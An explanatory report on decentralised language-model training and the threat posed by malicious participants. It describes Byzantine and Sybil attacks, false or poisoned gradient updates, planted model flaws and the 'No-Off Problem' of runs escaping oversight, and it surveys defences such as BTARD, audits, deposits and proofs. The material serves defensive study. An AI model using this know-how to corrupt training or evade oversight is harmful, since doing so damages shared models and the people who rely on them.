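# Does the threat of malicious participants keep large AI training runs from being open to anyone?

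## Open training runs and the problem of malicious participants

Decentralised training means training one AI model on computers that many separate parties contribute, usually over ordinary internet connections. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are normally trained in data centres where one company controls every machine. Since about 2024, several start-ups have instead trained models with billions of parameters on hardware scattered across continents, and some have let strangers take part. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* that any single participant in such a run can ruin it for everyone by sending incorrect updates, on purpose or by accident.

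### Training one model on many machines

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training repeats the same small step many times. In each step, the training program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text, works out which way to move each parameter to improve the prediction, and moves them all a little. The list of those directions is called the gradient.

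Data parallelism is the simplest way to share this work. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and all apply the same step, so the copies stay identical. Pipeline parallelism splits up the model instead. Each machine holds only some of the layers, sends its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers, and later receives gradients back from it. Participants in a pipeline therefore need only enough memory for their own layers, not the whole model.

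Engineers designed both methods for very fast connections. Links in a data centre carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, while a participant on the internet has a few hundred megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with plain data parallelism, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a model with 671 billion parameters would need about eight days to exchange one update and some 5,000 years to finish training.

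The way round this is to synchronise less often and send less each time. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) set out a method that several internet runs have since built on. Every worker starts a round from the same parameters and trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps. It then sends only the difference between its starting and final parameters, called the pseudo-gradient, instead of sending a gradient at every step. The workers' pseudo-gradients are averaged to update the shared model, and the next round begins. In the main test, on a model of 150 million parameters, eight workers that synchronised every 500 steps produced a model that predicted text slightly better than one trained by eight workers that synchronised at every step, with one five-hundredth of the communication.

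Synchronising less often lowers the model's quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies drift further apart as H grows, and their average becomes a poorer guide to how the model should change. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight hurts about as much as losing a third of the computing. Compression reduces traffic further by rounding each number to a few bits and sending only the largest ones. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report shrinking pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold. Pipelines need a different method because they have to send intermediate results across the network for every piece of text. Avraham and colleagues compressed those results roughly a hundredfold.

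All of this makes training over the internet possible, but it also makes cheating harder to detect. A pseudo-gradient summarizes hundreds of training steps, and nothing in it proves that the sender ran them. Someone else could repeat the steps, but having to repeat them for every update would leave little reason to distribute the work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) raised this objection to replication in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, long before anyone trained a language model this way.

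### What one false update can do

A Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including lying and colluding with others. The term comes from older work on distributed computing and covers broken machines as well as hostile ones. Blanchard and colleagues assume a worst case in which Byzantine workers know the rule that combines the updates, know what everyone else has sent, and can plan together. The attacker fraction is the share of participants, or of accepted updates, that an attacker controls. If f out of n participants are Byzantine, it is f/n.

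Suppose five participants each send an update for a single parameter, and the honest values lie around 1.1.

| Updates sent | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 (all honest) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, −54.2 (one false) | −10 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1000 (one false) | 200.84 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, −50, −50, −50 (three false) | −29.62 | −50 |

The liar chose the −54.2 in the second row to make the average come out at −10. It multiplied −10 by five and subtracted the sum of the four honest values, 4.2. The same calculation works for any target, and for a model with billions of parameters the liar does it once per parameter. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if a rule adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker can make the result equal any vector it likes. A liar who cannot see the other updates can't control the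 result this precisely, but can still wreck the model by sending a huge number.

The median (the middle value when the updates are sorted) is much harder to distort. Whatever the fifth participant sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1, because one false value can shift the middle by only one place. With two liars out of five, the median would still fall within the range of the three honest values, but three liars could set it to any value they chose.

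If half the participants are malicious, no rule that uses only the updates can reliably recover the honest result. For example, if three of six participants send +1 and the other three send −1, either group could be the honest one. The rule receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them. The error can be arbitrarily large because the attackers choose how far their values are from the honest ones.

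Attackers can distort the result even when they are fewer than half of the participants, and more so as they approach half. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule for combining updates by its worst-case error, which is the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of those updates. They show that this worst case can be finite only if fewer than half of the participants are attackers (n − 2f > 0, for n participants and f attackers), and that even then it is at least f/(n − 2f). With 100 participants, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 attackers, 2 for 40, and 24.5 for 49.

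Training can fail with fewer attackers when honest participants train on very different data, because their updates then disagree and false ones are harder to detect. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) tested an extreme case in which each of ten honest workers held images of only one handwritten digit. Training broke down before attackers made up a quarter of all workers, although existing theory had put the breaking point at half. A language-model run that gives participants similar web text should be less vulnerable, but half is best read as an upper limit on the share of attackers a run can tolerate.

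A rule can get past the one-half limit by using information from outside the list of updates. *Zeno* (2018) describes a rule that scores the updates and favours the best-scoring ones, and its convergence proof needs only one honest worker. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the server must hold its own validation data. The rule therefore assumes that whoever runs the server and chooses the data is honest, and participants have to trust them.

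Checking that participants did the computation would not close the gap either. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in convex learning problems, which have no misleading local low points, an attacker can do the same harm by computing honestly on doctored data as by sending invented gradients. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but the result is still a reason to be careful about treating evidence that a participant did the work as evidence of good faith. It also answers an old complaint that Byzantine participants exist only in theory, which has some force when trusted organisations own all the machines but much less when anybody can join.

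### One attacker under many names

Every guarantee that rests on comparing updates assumes a bound on f. In *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems*, Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov write that many systems built to survive attack require an upper bound on the corrupted fraction of participants. Ten universities training a model together can debate whether two of them might be compromised, but an open run has only a list of accounts, and one person can own any number of them.

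In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many participants to increase the fraction that are malicious. If twenty honest volunteers join a run with one account each and one attacker joins with twenty, the attacker controls half of the accounts. Taking the median then protects the run no better than taking the average.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the original analysis of the problem, Douceur examined how a computer could verify that two unfamiliar identities on a network belong to different parties. It could rely on a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or rely on others it has already accepted to vouch for them. Without an authority, only the last two methods remain, and he found flaws in both.

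Testing means giving each identity a task that one machine could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a set time. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass ten tests. And unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, an attacker can pass it under one name after another, without limit. Vouching also fails once the attackers hold as many accepted identities as the system requires vouchers, because they can then vouch for as many invented members as they please. Even a single weak machine can gain several identities if the honest members do not coordinate when they test. Douceur concluded that without a logically central authority, a Sybil attack is always possible, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system could meet.

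Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, avoid this problem by measuring each participant's share of a limited resource instead of counting names. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, describe the two usual methods. In Bitcoin, a participant's influence depends on how much computing power it uses to solve puzzles. In many newer systems, it depends on how much of the currency the participant has locked up as a deposit. An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting into a thousand accounts. The mathematical guarantees hold again if the attacker's share of the resource stays below a half or a third, depending on how reliable the network is. This relies on the economic assumption that no attacker will buy that much.

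A training run might naturally do the same and weight participants by the computing they contribute. But a puzzle takes a long time to solve and almost none to check, whereas a pseudo-gradient takes a long time to compute and may take just as long to verify. Until someone checks it, a made-up update from a laptop counts as much as a real one from a rack of expensive processors. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) observes that paying contributors makes the problem worse, because it gives people a reason to fake the work even if they have no wish to harm the model.

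### Who may join, who is trusted and who can afford it

Developers often call a run "permissionless", and the word blurs three separate matters.

Training runs differ in who may join. In a permissionless run, anyone with suitable hardware may take part without individual approval. In a whitelisted run, only participants approved in advance may contribute. A vetted consortium is narrower still, limited to known organisations that pool computers and trust one another by contract or reputation.

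Runs also differ in who holds the trusted roles. These are the jobs of admitting participants, scoring their work or averaging it, when the person or program doing the job could ruin the result and nobody checks it. The usual example is a validator, which scores submitted work and decides what enters the shared model. A run may let anyone join and still keep all of these roles for its operator. In this report, a run is partly permissionless if strangers may join but an operator keeps some of the roles or the power to admit and exclude participants.

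The third is who can afford the hardware. A training run that is open to anyone still excludes most hobbyists if it requires a machine that costs as much as a house.

A run can be open in one respect and restricted in another, so two runs can't always be ranked by openness. Lidin and colleagues used no whitelist, but a validator chose which contributions counted, and each participant was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors. Avraham and colleagues accepted consumer graphics cards, which made taking part far cheaper. But a gatekeeper program run by the operator decided which machines could join, and only the operator's own machines did the averaging. They state that the run "was not decentralized".

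### Two claims about where this leads

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinating party, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5, but no project had fully achieved decentralised training when the paper was written. Other writers mix the terms. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, for example, uses "decentralized" for a single developer working across several data centres. Distributed and decentralised training share most of their algorithms but not their security problem, because a company that links its own sites has no strangers to guard against.

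There is some evidence that security needs push decentralised runs back toward vetted groups. Gorbunov and colleagues found that the defences available at the time often added redundant communication or sent every update through a trusted server, which made them impractical for models with billions of parameters. Long describes an early volunteer run that admitted only participants on an allow-list and assumed that all their gradients were correct. He lists five properties that open training needs, including Byzantine tolerance, and at the end of 2024 he knew of no system that had all five. He adds that the Byzantine-tolerant methods he surveyed do not carry over to models split between machines, as in a pipeline. Epoch AI also considers trust a real difficulty, but does not expect it to stop training at scale.

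The second claim is that distributed computing puts frontier-class training, which uses about as much computing as the largest current runs, beyond governance. Much AI policy relies on large data centres being few and easy to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the worry that developers could spread out their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring. Kryś and colleagues add that a truly leaderless run might have nobody to hold accountable and no off switch. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" but argues that open training would lower the overall risk. He is the founder of a company that builds such systems, so he has a stake in that view. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the fears are overstated. Epoch AI also thinks training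 runs over the internet are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade.

If open runs can defend themselves only by keeping a whitelist or having an operator control admission, a regulator would have a list of names, or at least an operator, to approach. The second claim would then be much weaker for decentralised training. It would be just as strong for a single developer who quietly spreads a run across many sites, because that developer never needed to trust strangers.

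## Defences with proofs, how many attackers they tolerate and what they cost

Gorbunov and colleagues designed a protocol, Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), to let strangers train a model together without being screened first. It has no central server and no peer that the others have to trust. The researchers proved that training still succeeds if fewer than half of the peers are malicious. BTARD limits the harm that a false update can do in one step, then finds and bans the sender. Other methods make several machines repeat each piece of work, or require a mathematical proof that it is correct. Some of those methods work even when most participants are malicious, but they need far more computing.

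### How peers check one another in BTARD

Gorbunov and colleagues designed BTARD for data parallelism on public data. At every step, a public random seed determines which batch each peer must process, so any peer can recompute the gradient another should have sent.

Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into as many parts as there are peers, and publishes a hash of each part, which is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the data. Each peer then collects everyone's version of one part, combines them, and sends out the result. Because the peers share the averaging, the traffic per peer hardly grows as more join.

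To combine the updates, the peers use a rule called CenteredClip instead of a plain average. It finds the value x at which the pulls of all the updates cancel out, with a limit τ on how hard each one can pull:

Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

Here gᵢ is the update from peer i, and ‖gᵢ − x‖ is its distance from x. Without the limit, x would be the average. In the earlier example, four honest values between 0.9 and 1.2 and one false value of 1,000 average 200.84. With τ = 1, the false value's distance from x counts as only 1, and x is 1.3. With τ = 0.1, x is 1.1, the same as the median.

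Attackers can still push the model slightly off course at every step, so BTARD adds random checks. Nobody should be able to predict or influence who gets checked, and there is no trusted server to make the choice, so the peers generate a random number together. Each peer picks a random string and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are published, everyone reveals their strings, which are combined into the shared random number. No peer can change its string after seeing the others, because the new string would not match its hash. If a peer dislikes the outcome and refuses to reveal its string, the others ban it and repeat the process.

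The random number selects a few validators and one peer for each to check. A validator recomputes that peer's gradient instead of computing a new one, and compares the hashes. If they differ, it accuses the peer. Everyone else then recomputes the disputed gradient and bans whichever of the two was lying. Each false accusation gets an attacker banned, so attackers can slow the run this way only a limited number of times.

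A malicious peer might also send an honest gradient but combine its own part wrongly. Checking this directly would require every peer to download all the others' updates. Instead, the shared random number also sets a random direction, and each peer publishes one number measuring how strongly its clipped update pulls in that direction. If the result is right, these numbers add up to zero. The peers publish hashes of their results before they learn the direction, so they can't choose an error that would pass the test.

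Some violations are visible to only one peer, for example when another peer refuses to send it data. The affected peer can then remove the offender, but must leave the run too. Honest peers never do this to each other, so every such removal takes out at least one attacker. If 7 of 16 peers are malicious and one of them uses this rule to remove an honest peer, 6 of the remaining 14 are malicious, a slightly smaller share than before.

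### What the proof requires

Gorbunov and colleagues proved that if the target accuracy is high enough, BTARD needs about as many steps as ordinary training without attackers. Each violation has some chance of getting the peer permanently banned, so attackers can interfere only a limited number of times, and clipping limits the damage they do each time.

The proof assumes that attackers are fewer than half of the peers, and that the list of peers is fixed at the start and can only shrink. All peers need access to the full training data, which suits public web text but not participants' private files. The proof also places conditions on the loss function and on how much gradients vary from batch to batch. Gorbunov and colleagues consider one of these conditions unrealistic for some language models, so they offer a variant with extra clipping. Their proof for the variant covers only convex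 problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. They used this variant in their language-model experiments, so the proof does not cover those experiments.

BTARD is also a poor fit for recent training runs over the internet. Its peers exchange gradients at every step, and the cloud machines in its main language-model test had connections of one gibibyte per second, more than a hundred times the typical home upload speed. Applying its checks to pseudo-gradients would mean repeating hundreds of training steps for every check.

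### How BTARD did under attack

In the most thorough tests, seven of the 16 peers training ResNet-18, a small image classifier, were attackers. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the other peers had banned them. Some reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 1,000, while others trained on wrong labels or sent gradients that were 1,000 steps old. In the subtlest attack, "A Little Is Enough", the attackers coordinated their values to shift the result while staying within the normal spread.

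With strict clipping, one validator per step was enough to counter every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. The model then quickly recovered its earlier accuracy. Bans usually took no more than 150 steps, which is plausible because a rough calculation from the odds of an honest validator being assigned to check an attacker gives an average of about 40 steps to remove all seven. Several other robust rules failed against most of the attacks, even with a trusted server. When nobody attacked, strict clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6%.

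Gorbunov and colleagues trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 cloud machines with one graphics card each. The model has only about 18 million parameters because it reuses the same weights in every layer. Seven attackers pushed the loss up, sometimes a lot, but the model recovered much faster than it could have reached the same point from scratch. In a larger test with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, four validators per step were enough to ban every attacker within 100 to 150 steps, and the model was back on its original course after about 150 steps.

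These results come close to the theoretical limit of one half, but the evidence is thin. Gorbunov and colleagues ran the 64-machine test only once for each of two attacks. They also left the "A Little Is Enough" attack out of the language-model tests because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step. The 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues trained is about 4,000 times as large as ALBERT-large.

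The protection added little overhead. In both language-model set-ups, the validators used one-sixteenth of the computing. Clipping added less than 3% to the time per step in normal operation and less than 4% under attack.

### Repeating the work on several machines

Replication is the simplest way to check a stranger's work. Several machines do the same task, and the run accepts the majority answer. EXO Labs' *Edge-Verified Machine Learning* points out that the computation required grows with the number of copies, while few copies give little security. With three copies, the run needs three times the computation, and two colluding machines can still outvote the third. If one attacker controls 10% of all machines and the groups of three are random, the attacker has a majority in about 3% of groups. With 30% of the machines, it has a majority in about 22%.

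Gensyn, a start-up building a market for computing power, argues in its announcement, Gensyn's *Verde*, that repeating every task would be too expensive and that a whitelist would shut out the many small suppliers it wants to attract. Instead, it uses refereed delegation, which *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Two or more trainers do the same job, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. The result is correct if at least one trainer is honest, even if all the others collude.

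The referee can settle a dispute without repeating the whole job. If two trainers start from the same model and end with different ones, they must have diverged at some first step. Both trainers send hashes of the model at intervals during training, and the referee finds the interval in which the hashes first differ. The trainers rerun that interval and send hashes at shorter intervals, repeating the process until only one step remains. With 20 saved copies of the model per round, each trainer reruns less than 6% of the job. The referee then finds the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the trainers disagree. It recomputes only that operation, using about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

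This works only if honest machines produce results that are identical to the last bit, and normally they don't. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics cards add numbers in different orders. A referee comparing hashes would therefore record a dispute between two honest trainers. BTARD has the same weakness, because its validators also compare hashes. In the main language-model test, every machine had the same model of graphics card.

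Arun and colleagues used a software library called RepOps to fix the order of operations. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 126% longer. With two trainers, total processor time is therefore about 3.3 times that of plain training for the smaller model on an A100, and about 4.5 times that of plain fine-tuning for the larger one. RepOps ran on only one graphics card per trainer and used 32-bit numbers, although many models train in 16-bit formats, which require less computation.

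Exact reproducibility has since become more practical. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a pretraining run in which anyone can audit any step, using Nvidia graphics cards, ordinary processors or Apple computers. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), fixing the order of additions in one system for running models reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 has a fully deterministic training system. But determinism only means that the same machine always gives the same result, while a volunteer run needs different machines to agree. Another option is to tolerate small differences. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called TAO that predicts how far honest machines should differ when they run a model. Tolerating these differences avoids the slowdown but lets attackers introduce small errors.

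Verde is still unproven in a large open run. Gensyn's network went live in April 2026 with a markets application, and *Gensyn's Vision*, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, listed auditable training among the products still to be built.

### Proving the work mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data that lets anyone check that a stated computation is correct, without revealing private inputs. A participant could attach one to every update. The run would then depend on sound cryptography and would not need an honest majority or a second machine to repeat the work. Checking a proof takes seconds or less.

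The problem is the time it takes to produce a proof. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If every participant had to do this, a network of a thousand processors would train about as fast as one processor working without proofs. They also list a faster system that proves a step in 17 to 31 seconds on several processors, but give no model size for it.

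Even the factor of 1,000, which comes from *VeriLoRA* (2025), applies to an easy case, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on. The prover can lock in the frozen weights once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds, and reuse that work at every step. Pretraining doesn't allow this reuse because all the weights change at every step. Kaizen, an earlier system that proved full training steps, took 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with only 10.1 million parameters, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

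Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The trainer locks in the model, an auditor then picks texts to test it on, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. By their estimate, the main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion, however long the training was. This could help a buyer or regulator check claims about a model, but it would not protect an open run from a participant who plants a hidden flaw, because a flawed model can still predict the auditor's texts well.

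| Method | Reported cost | Where the figure comes from | What has to be trusted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and random checks | 1/16 of the computing, plus under 4% more time | ALBERT-large, about 18 million parameters | More than half of the peers | Gorbunov and colleagues |
| Replication on three machines | 3 times the computing | Arithmetic, at any size | Two of the three machines | EXO Labs |
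| Refereed recomputation with two trainers | About 3.3 times the computing | Llama, 1 billion parameters, one A100 | One of the two trainers, and the referee | Arun and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | About 1,000 times the computing | Fine-tuning at 3 to 13 billion parameters | The cryptography | Xia and colleagues |

### How many false steps an audit catches

Checking a random sample is much cheaper than checking everything. Suppose an honest auditor recomputes a share p of all steps. A participant who sends k false steps escapes every check with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching them at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5%, this gives:

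| False steps sent | Chance of catching the sender |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 90 | 99% |

The audit adds about 5% to the computing. Recomputing 1% of steps would add less, but the chance of catching the sender would then reach 50% only after 69 false steps.

If 5% of steps are audited, a participant who always cheats gets 19 false steps through on average before being caught. That may be acceptable if the cheat only wants to be paid for work it didn't do, but a saboteur may need only one false update if the run uses plain averaging. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) rejects random sampling for pipelines because some attacks do their damage within a few steps. Audits therefore need to be combined with a defence such as clipping, which keeps the harm small until an audit catches the attacker.

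A 5% audit can also add well over 5% to the total compute time. If participants have different hardware, all of them must use reproducible operations at every step, because nobody knows in advance which steps the auditor will pick. With the 67% slowdown that Arun and colleagues measured, the total would be about 1.75 times that of plain training. In a run that uses pseudo-gradients, the auditor also has to repeat whole rounds. With 500 steps per round, 14 false rounds amount to 7,000 steps of work that nobody did.

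### When a banned attacker comes back

All of this assumes that bans are permanent. If new accounts are free, a banned attacker can open another and continue, so bans no longer deter it. At an audit rate of 5%, 95% of its false steps keep getting through indefinitely. BTARD's proof also fails, because attackers can interfere an unlimited number of times.

Gorbunov and colleagues suggest putting newcomers on probation. A new peer computes gradients like everyone else, but the others use them only to check that the newcomer is doing the work. It becomes a full member after randomly chosen validators have approved its work T times. From then on it must keep working at every step, because one missing or false result gets it banned. At most one newcomer can be on probation for every two full members.

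This makes it pointless to split one machine between several accounts. If an attacker with one graphics card uses it half the time for each of two accounts and fakes the rest of the work, each account passes a check with probability 1/2. With T = 10, the expected number of surviving accounts is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002, whereas running one account honestly leaves one surviving account. Influence therefore depends on computing power, as in Bitcoin.

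A banned attacker must also do honest computing to rejoin. In a run the size of the 64-machine test, with four validators per step and 31 attackers, a newcomer would wait about 31 steps for each approval from an honest validator. With T = 10, that means about 310 steps of honest computing, roughly twice as long as the model needed to recover from the attack. The attacker can then attack again, so the run has to survive repeated attacks.

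Probation also wastes some of honest peers' work, because their first few hundred gradients go unused. The scheme holds only if attackers have somewhat less than half of the total computing power, because malicious validators can approve one another without doing the work and use the time saved to support more accounts. Gorbunov and colleagues call the scheme a heuristic and give no convergence proof for it.

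With a deposit, attackers who are caught lose money instead. Suppose audits check a fraction p of steps and catch every false step they check. An attacker gains g from each false step that gets through and loses a deposit D when caught. Each attempt is then worth (1 − p)g − pD on average, which is negative if D is greater than g(1 − p)/p. The deposit therefore has to be more than 19 times the gain from one false step at an audit rate of 5%, and more than 99 times at 1%.

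Deposits work well against people who cheat for profit, since a run's organisers know roughly what they pay per step. But a saboteur may value a ruined model at far more than that. At a 5% audit rate, a saboteur gets an average of 19 false steps through for each deposit lost, so deposits make sabotage more expensive but don't prevent it. They also keep out honest people who can't spare the money, as EXO Labs points out. Someone still has to do the auditing, and if auditors earn money only when they expose a cheat, they have little reason to check while everyone is honest, so cheating becomes profitable again. EXO Labs concludes that some fraud will always get through under such a system.

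Identity checks go further, because they can make it hard for a banned attacker to return, even one willing to pay. EXO Labs proposes using the security hardware in phones and computers, which can prove that a device is genuine and runs approved software. Each device gets one credential and loses it permanently if random rechecks find a false result. EXO Labs estimates the overhead at 5%, assuming that it costs $2,000 to hack a device. An attacker would need a new device for each new identity, but honest people who already own a suitable device would pay nothing to join.

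However, this brings back a trusted role, because a network operator issues the credentials and decides which software to approve. Everyone must also trust the device manufacturers. Checking passports would give the operator even more control. Either way, the run has the central authority that Douceur considered necessary against Sybil attacks. One of BTARD's designers, Alexander Borzunov, also helped create an authentication protocol for another volunteer project, which Diskin, Bukhtiyarov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2021) described in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*.

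Probation and deposits let a run stay permissionless, but they require participants to commit computing power or money, which favours those who have plenty of either. Identity checks are less of a burden on honest newcomers but make the run partly permissionless at best.

### Attacker shares tested on language models

In the 2021 experiments on ALBERT-large, close to half of the peers were malicious, either 7 of 16 (44%) or 31 of 64 (48%). More recent tests use larger models but smaller shares of attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained pipeline models with 0.4 to 4 billion parameters while 25% to 37.5% of the workers at each stage were malicious. They relied on trusted verifiers and usually let only some of the attackers act at once.

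The results for Verde and for zero-knowledge proofs measure how much computation it takes to check honest work, not how training holds up under attack, so they don't fill this gap. Neither method's guarantees depend on a particular share of attackers, but nobody has shown that either method is practical for a large open run. Larger open runs have instead used checks that need less computation. One is Gauntlet, which a validator used to score the updates for Lidin and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model. Another is TOPLOC, which checks text that untrusted workers generate for later stages of training.

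## Runs restricted to chosen machines: INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience and Orion-100B

INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience and Orion-100B are language models with 10, 40 and 100 billion parameters that their developers trained over the internet. None of the runs let strangers connect their own machines. All three developers say they want open participation, and all had ordinary engineering reasons to put it off, such as slow connections or a need for large, reliable machines. Macrocosmos, which trained Orion-100B, had tried an open run the year before, but it collapsed almost at once, partly because of attacks.

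### INTELLECT-1 and its rented servers

Prime Intellect, a start-up that rents out computing power, trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. The run, described in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), covered 1 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text. It began with four nodes (servers with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors each) and grew to 14, so it used at most 112 processors at once, spread over five countries. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the processors. The finished model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 35.1% of LLaMA-7B, which Meta had trained on the same amount of text.

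Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute through the company's platform. Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute* told contributors to choose the software image made for the run, rent a server with eight H100s, and wait for it to appear on a dashboard. People who owned suitable servers found only "Coming soon" and an invitation to sign up for updates.

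Lidin and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 as a whitelisted run, but the whitelist seems to have applied to machines more than to people. INTELLECT-1's acknowledgements list companies such as Hugging Face alongside contributors identified only by online handles. Someone Prime Intellect knew only by a nickname could apparently pay for a server if it ran Prime Intellect's software.

That software had no defence against a dishonest node. Every 100 steps, the nodes took a plain average of their pseudo-gradients, and a single dishonest node can set a plain average to any value. They computed the average by passing data around a ring, where each node received a running total from one neighbour, added its own values and sent the result to the next. A dishonest node could therefore have changed the other nodes' contributions as well as its own, and no node saw the separate updates it would have needed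 to detect this. The nodes also rounded their values to eight bits, which cut off extremes, but each sender set the cut-off from the spread of its own values, so a dishonest node could have raised it by making all its values larger.

Jaghouar and colleagues focused on handling machines that crash. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed during averaging, the others repeated the calculation without it. When four of twelve nodes dropped out at once, the team had to restart from a saved copy of the model. New nodes downloaded the current model from another node and had no stated way to check that it was genuine. A dishonest node would have passed every test as long as it kept sending its signal on time.

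Jaghouar and colleagues do not say why the run kept out other people's hardware, but the obstacles they describe are technical rather than concerns about dishonest participants. All nodes had to join one virtual private network, because the communication software worked only with private addresses. Every server had to hold the whole model, and one slow server would have kept the others waiting at each synchronisation. In its launch announcement, the company predicted that each synchronisation would take less than a minute, but the median was 103 seconds within the United States and 469 seconds across three continents. In the three-continent set-up, the processors stood idle for 17% of the time. Using identical rented servers was a sensible way to limit these problems.

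Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* listed a larger network, economic incentives and further optimisation as the next steps, without mentioning security. *INTELLECT-2*, the company's announcement of its next run, came closer to giving security as a reason. It credits TOPLOC, the check on generated text, with allowing the company to "truly open up participation", which suggests that the lack of a check had held it back before. But this is a product announcement, and TOPLOC could not have caught a false pseudo-gradient. INTELLECT-1 is therefore weak evidence that security keeps runs closed. The team had no defence and did not admit strangers' machines, but it might have made the same choice if every stranger had been honest.

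### Psyche Consilience, a blockchain coordinator with a whitelist

Nous Research, which develops open language models, built a network called Psyche to train them. A 2024 test used machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, in effect a vetted consortium. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* then set out the plan for a public test network. The company would at first whitelist the computers and screen their owners in a "centralized (trusted) environment", then move to permissionless participation over time. Anyone interested had to get in touch by email.

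Consilience was the Psyche network's first big run, in 2025. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan to train the model on 20 trillion tokens. A program called the coordinator ran on Solana, a blockchain. It kept the list of participants, used random numbers to assign data to them, and moved the run from one phase to the next. In an ordinary run, an operator does these jobs and the participants have to trust it. On Psyche, anyone could inspect the coordinator's rules. But the program could not detect false updates, and Nous Research still decided whose computers could join.

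At each step, some participants also acted as witnesses, sending the coordinator a compressed list of whose results had reached them. The list can show that an update arrived, but not whether it was correct. The coordinator could also remove a node if enough others reported that it was not responding. This is a reasonable way to remove crashed machines when participants are whitelisted, but in an open run, one person with many accounts could use it to expel honest participants.

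To check updates, Nous Research wanted to give the same data to two nodes and compare their results. An exact comparison, like the ones in BTARD and Verde, would have rejected honest nodes' work. Their results differed through rounding, and also because the nodes exchanged only compressed updates and never averaged their full copies of the model, which left the copies slightly different. The company therefore looked for measures of similarity. One is the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two nodes each send the 100 largest components of their updates and 90 of these match, the index is 90/110, or about 0.82. The index ignores the components' values and order, so Nous Research added measures of how far the values differ and in how many positions.

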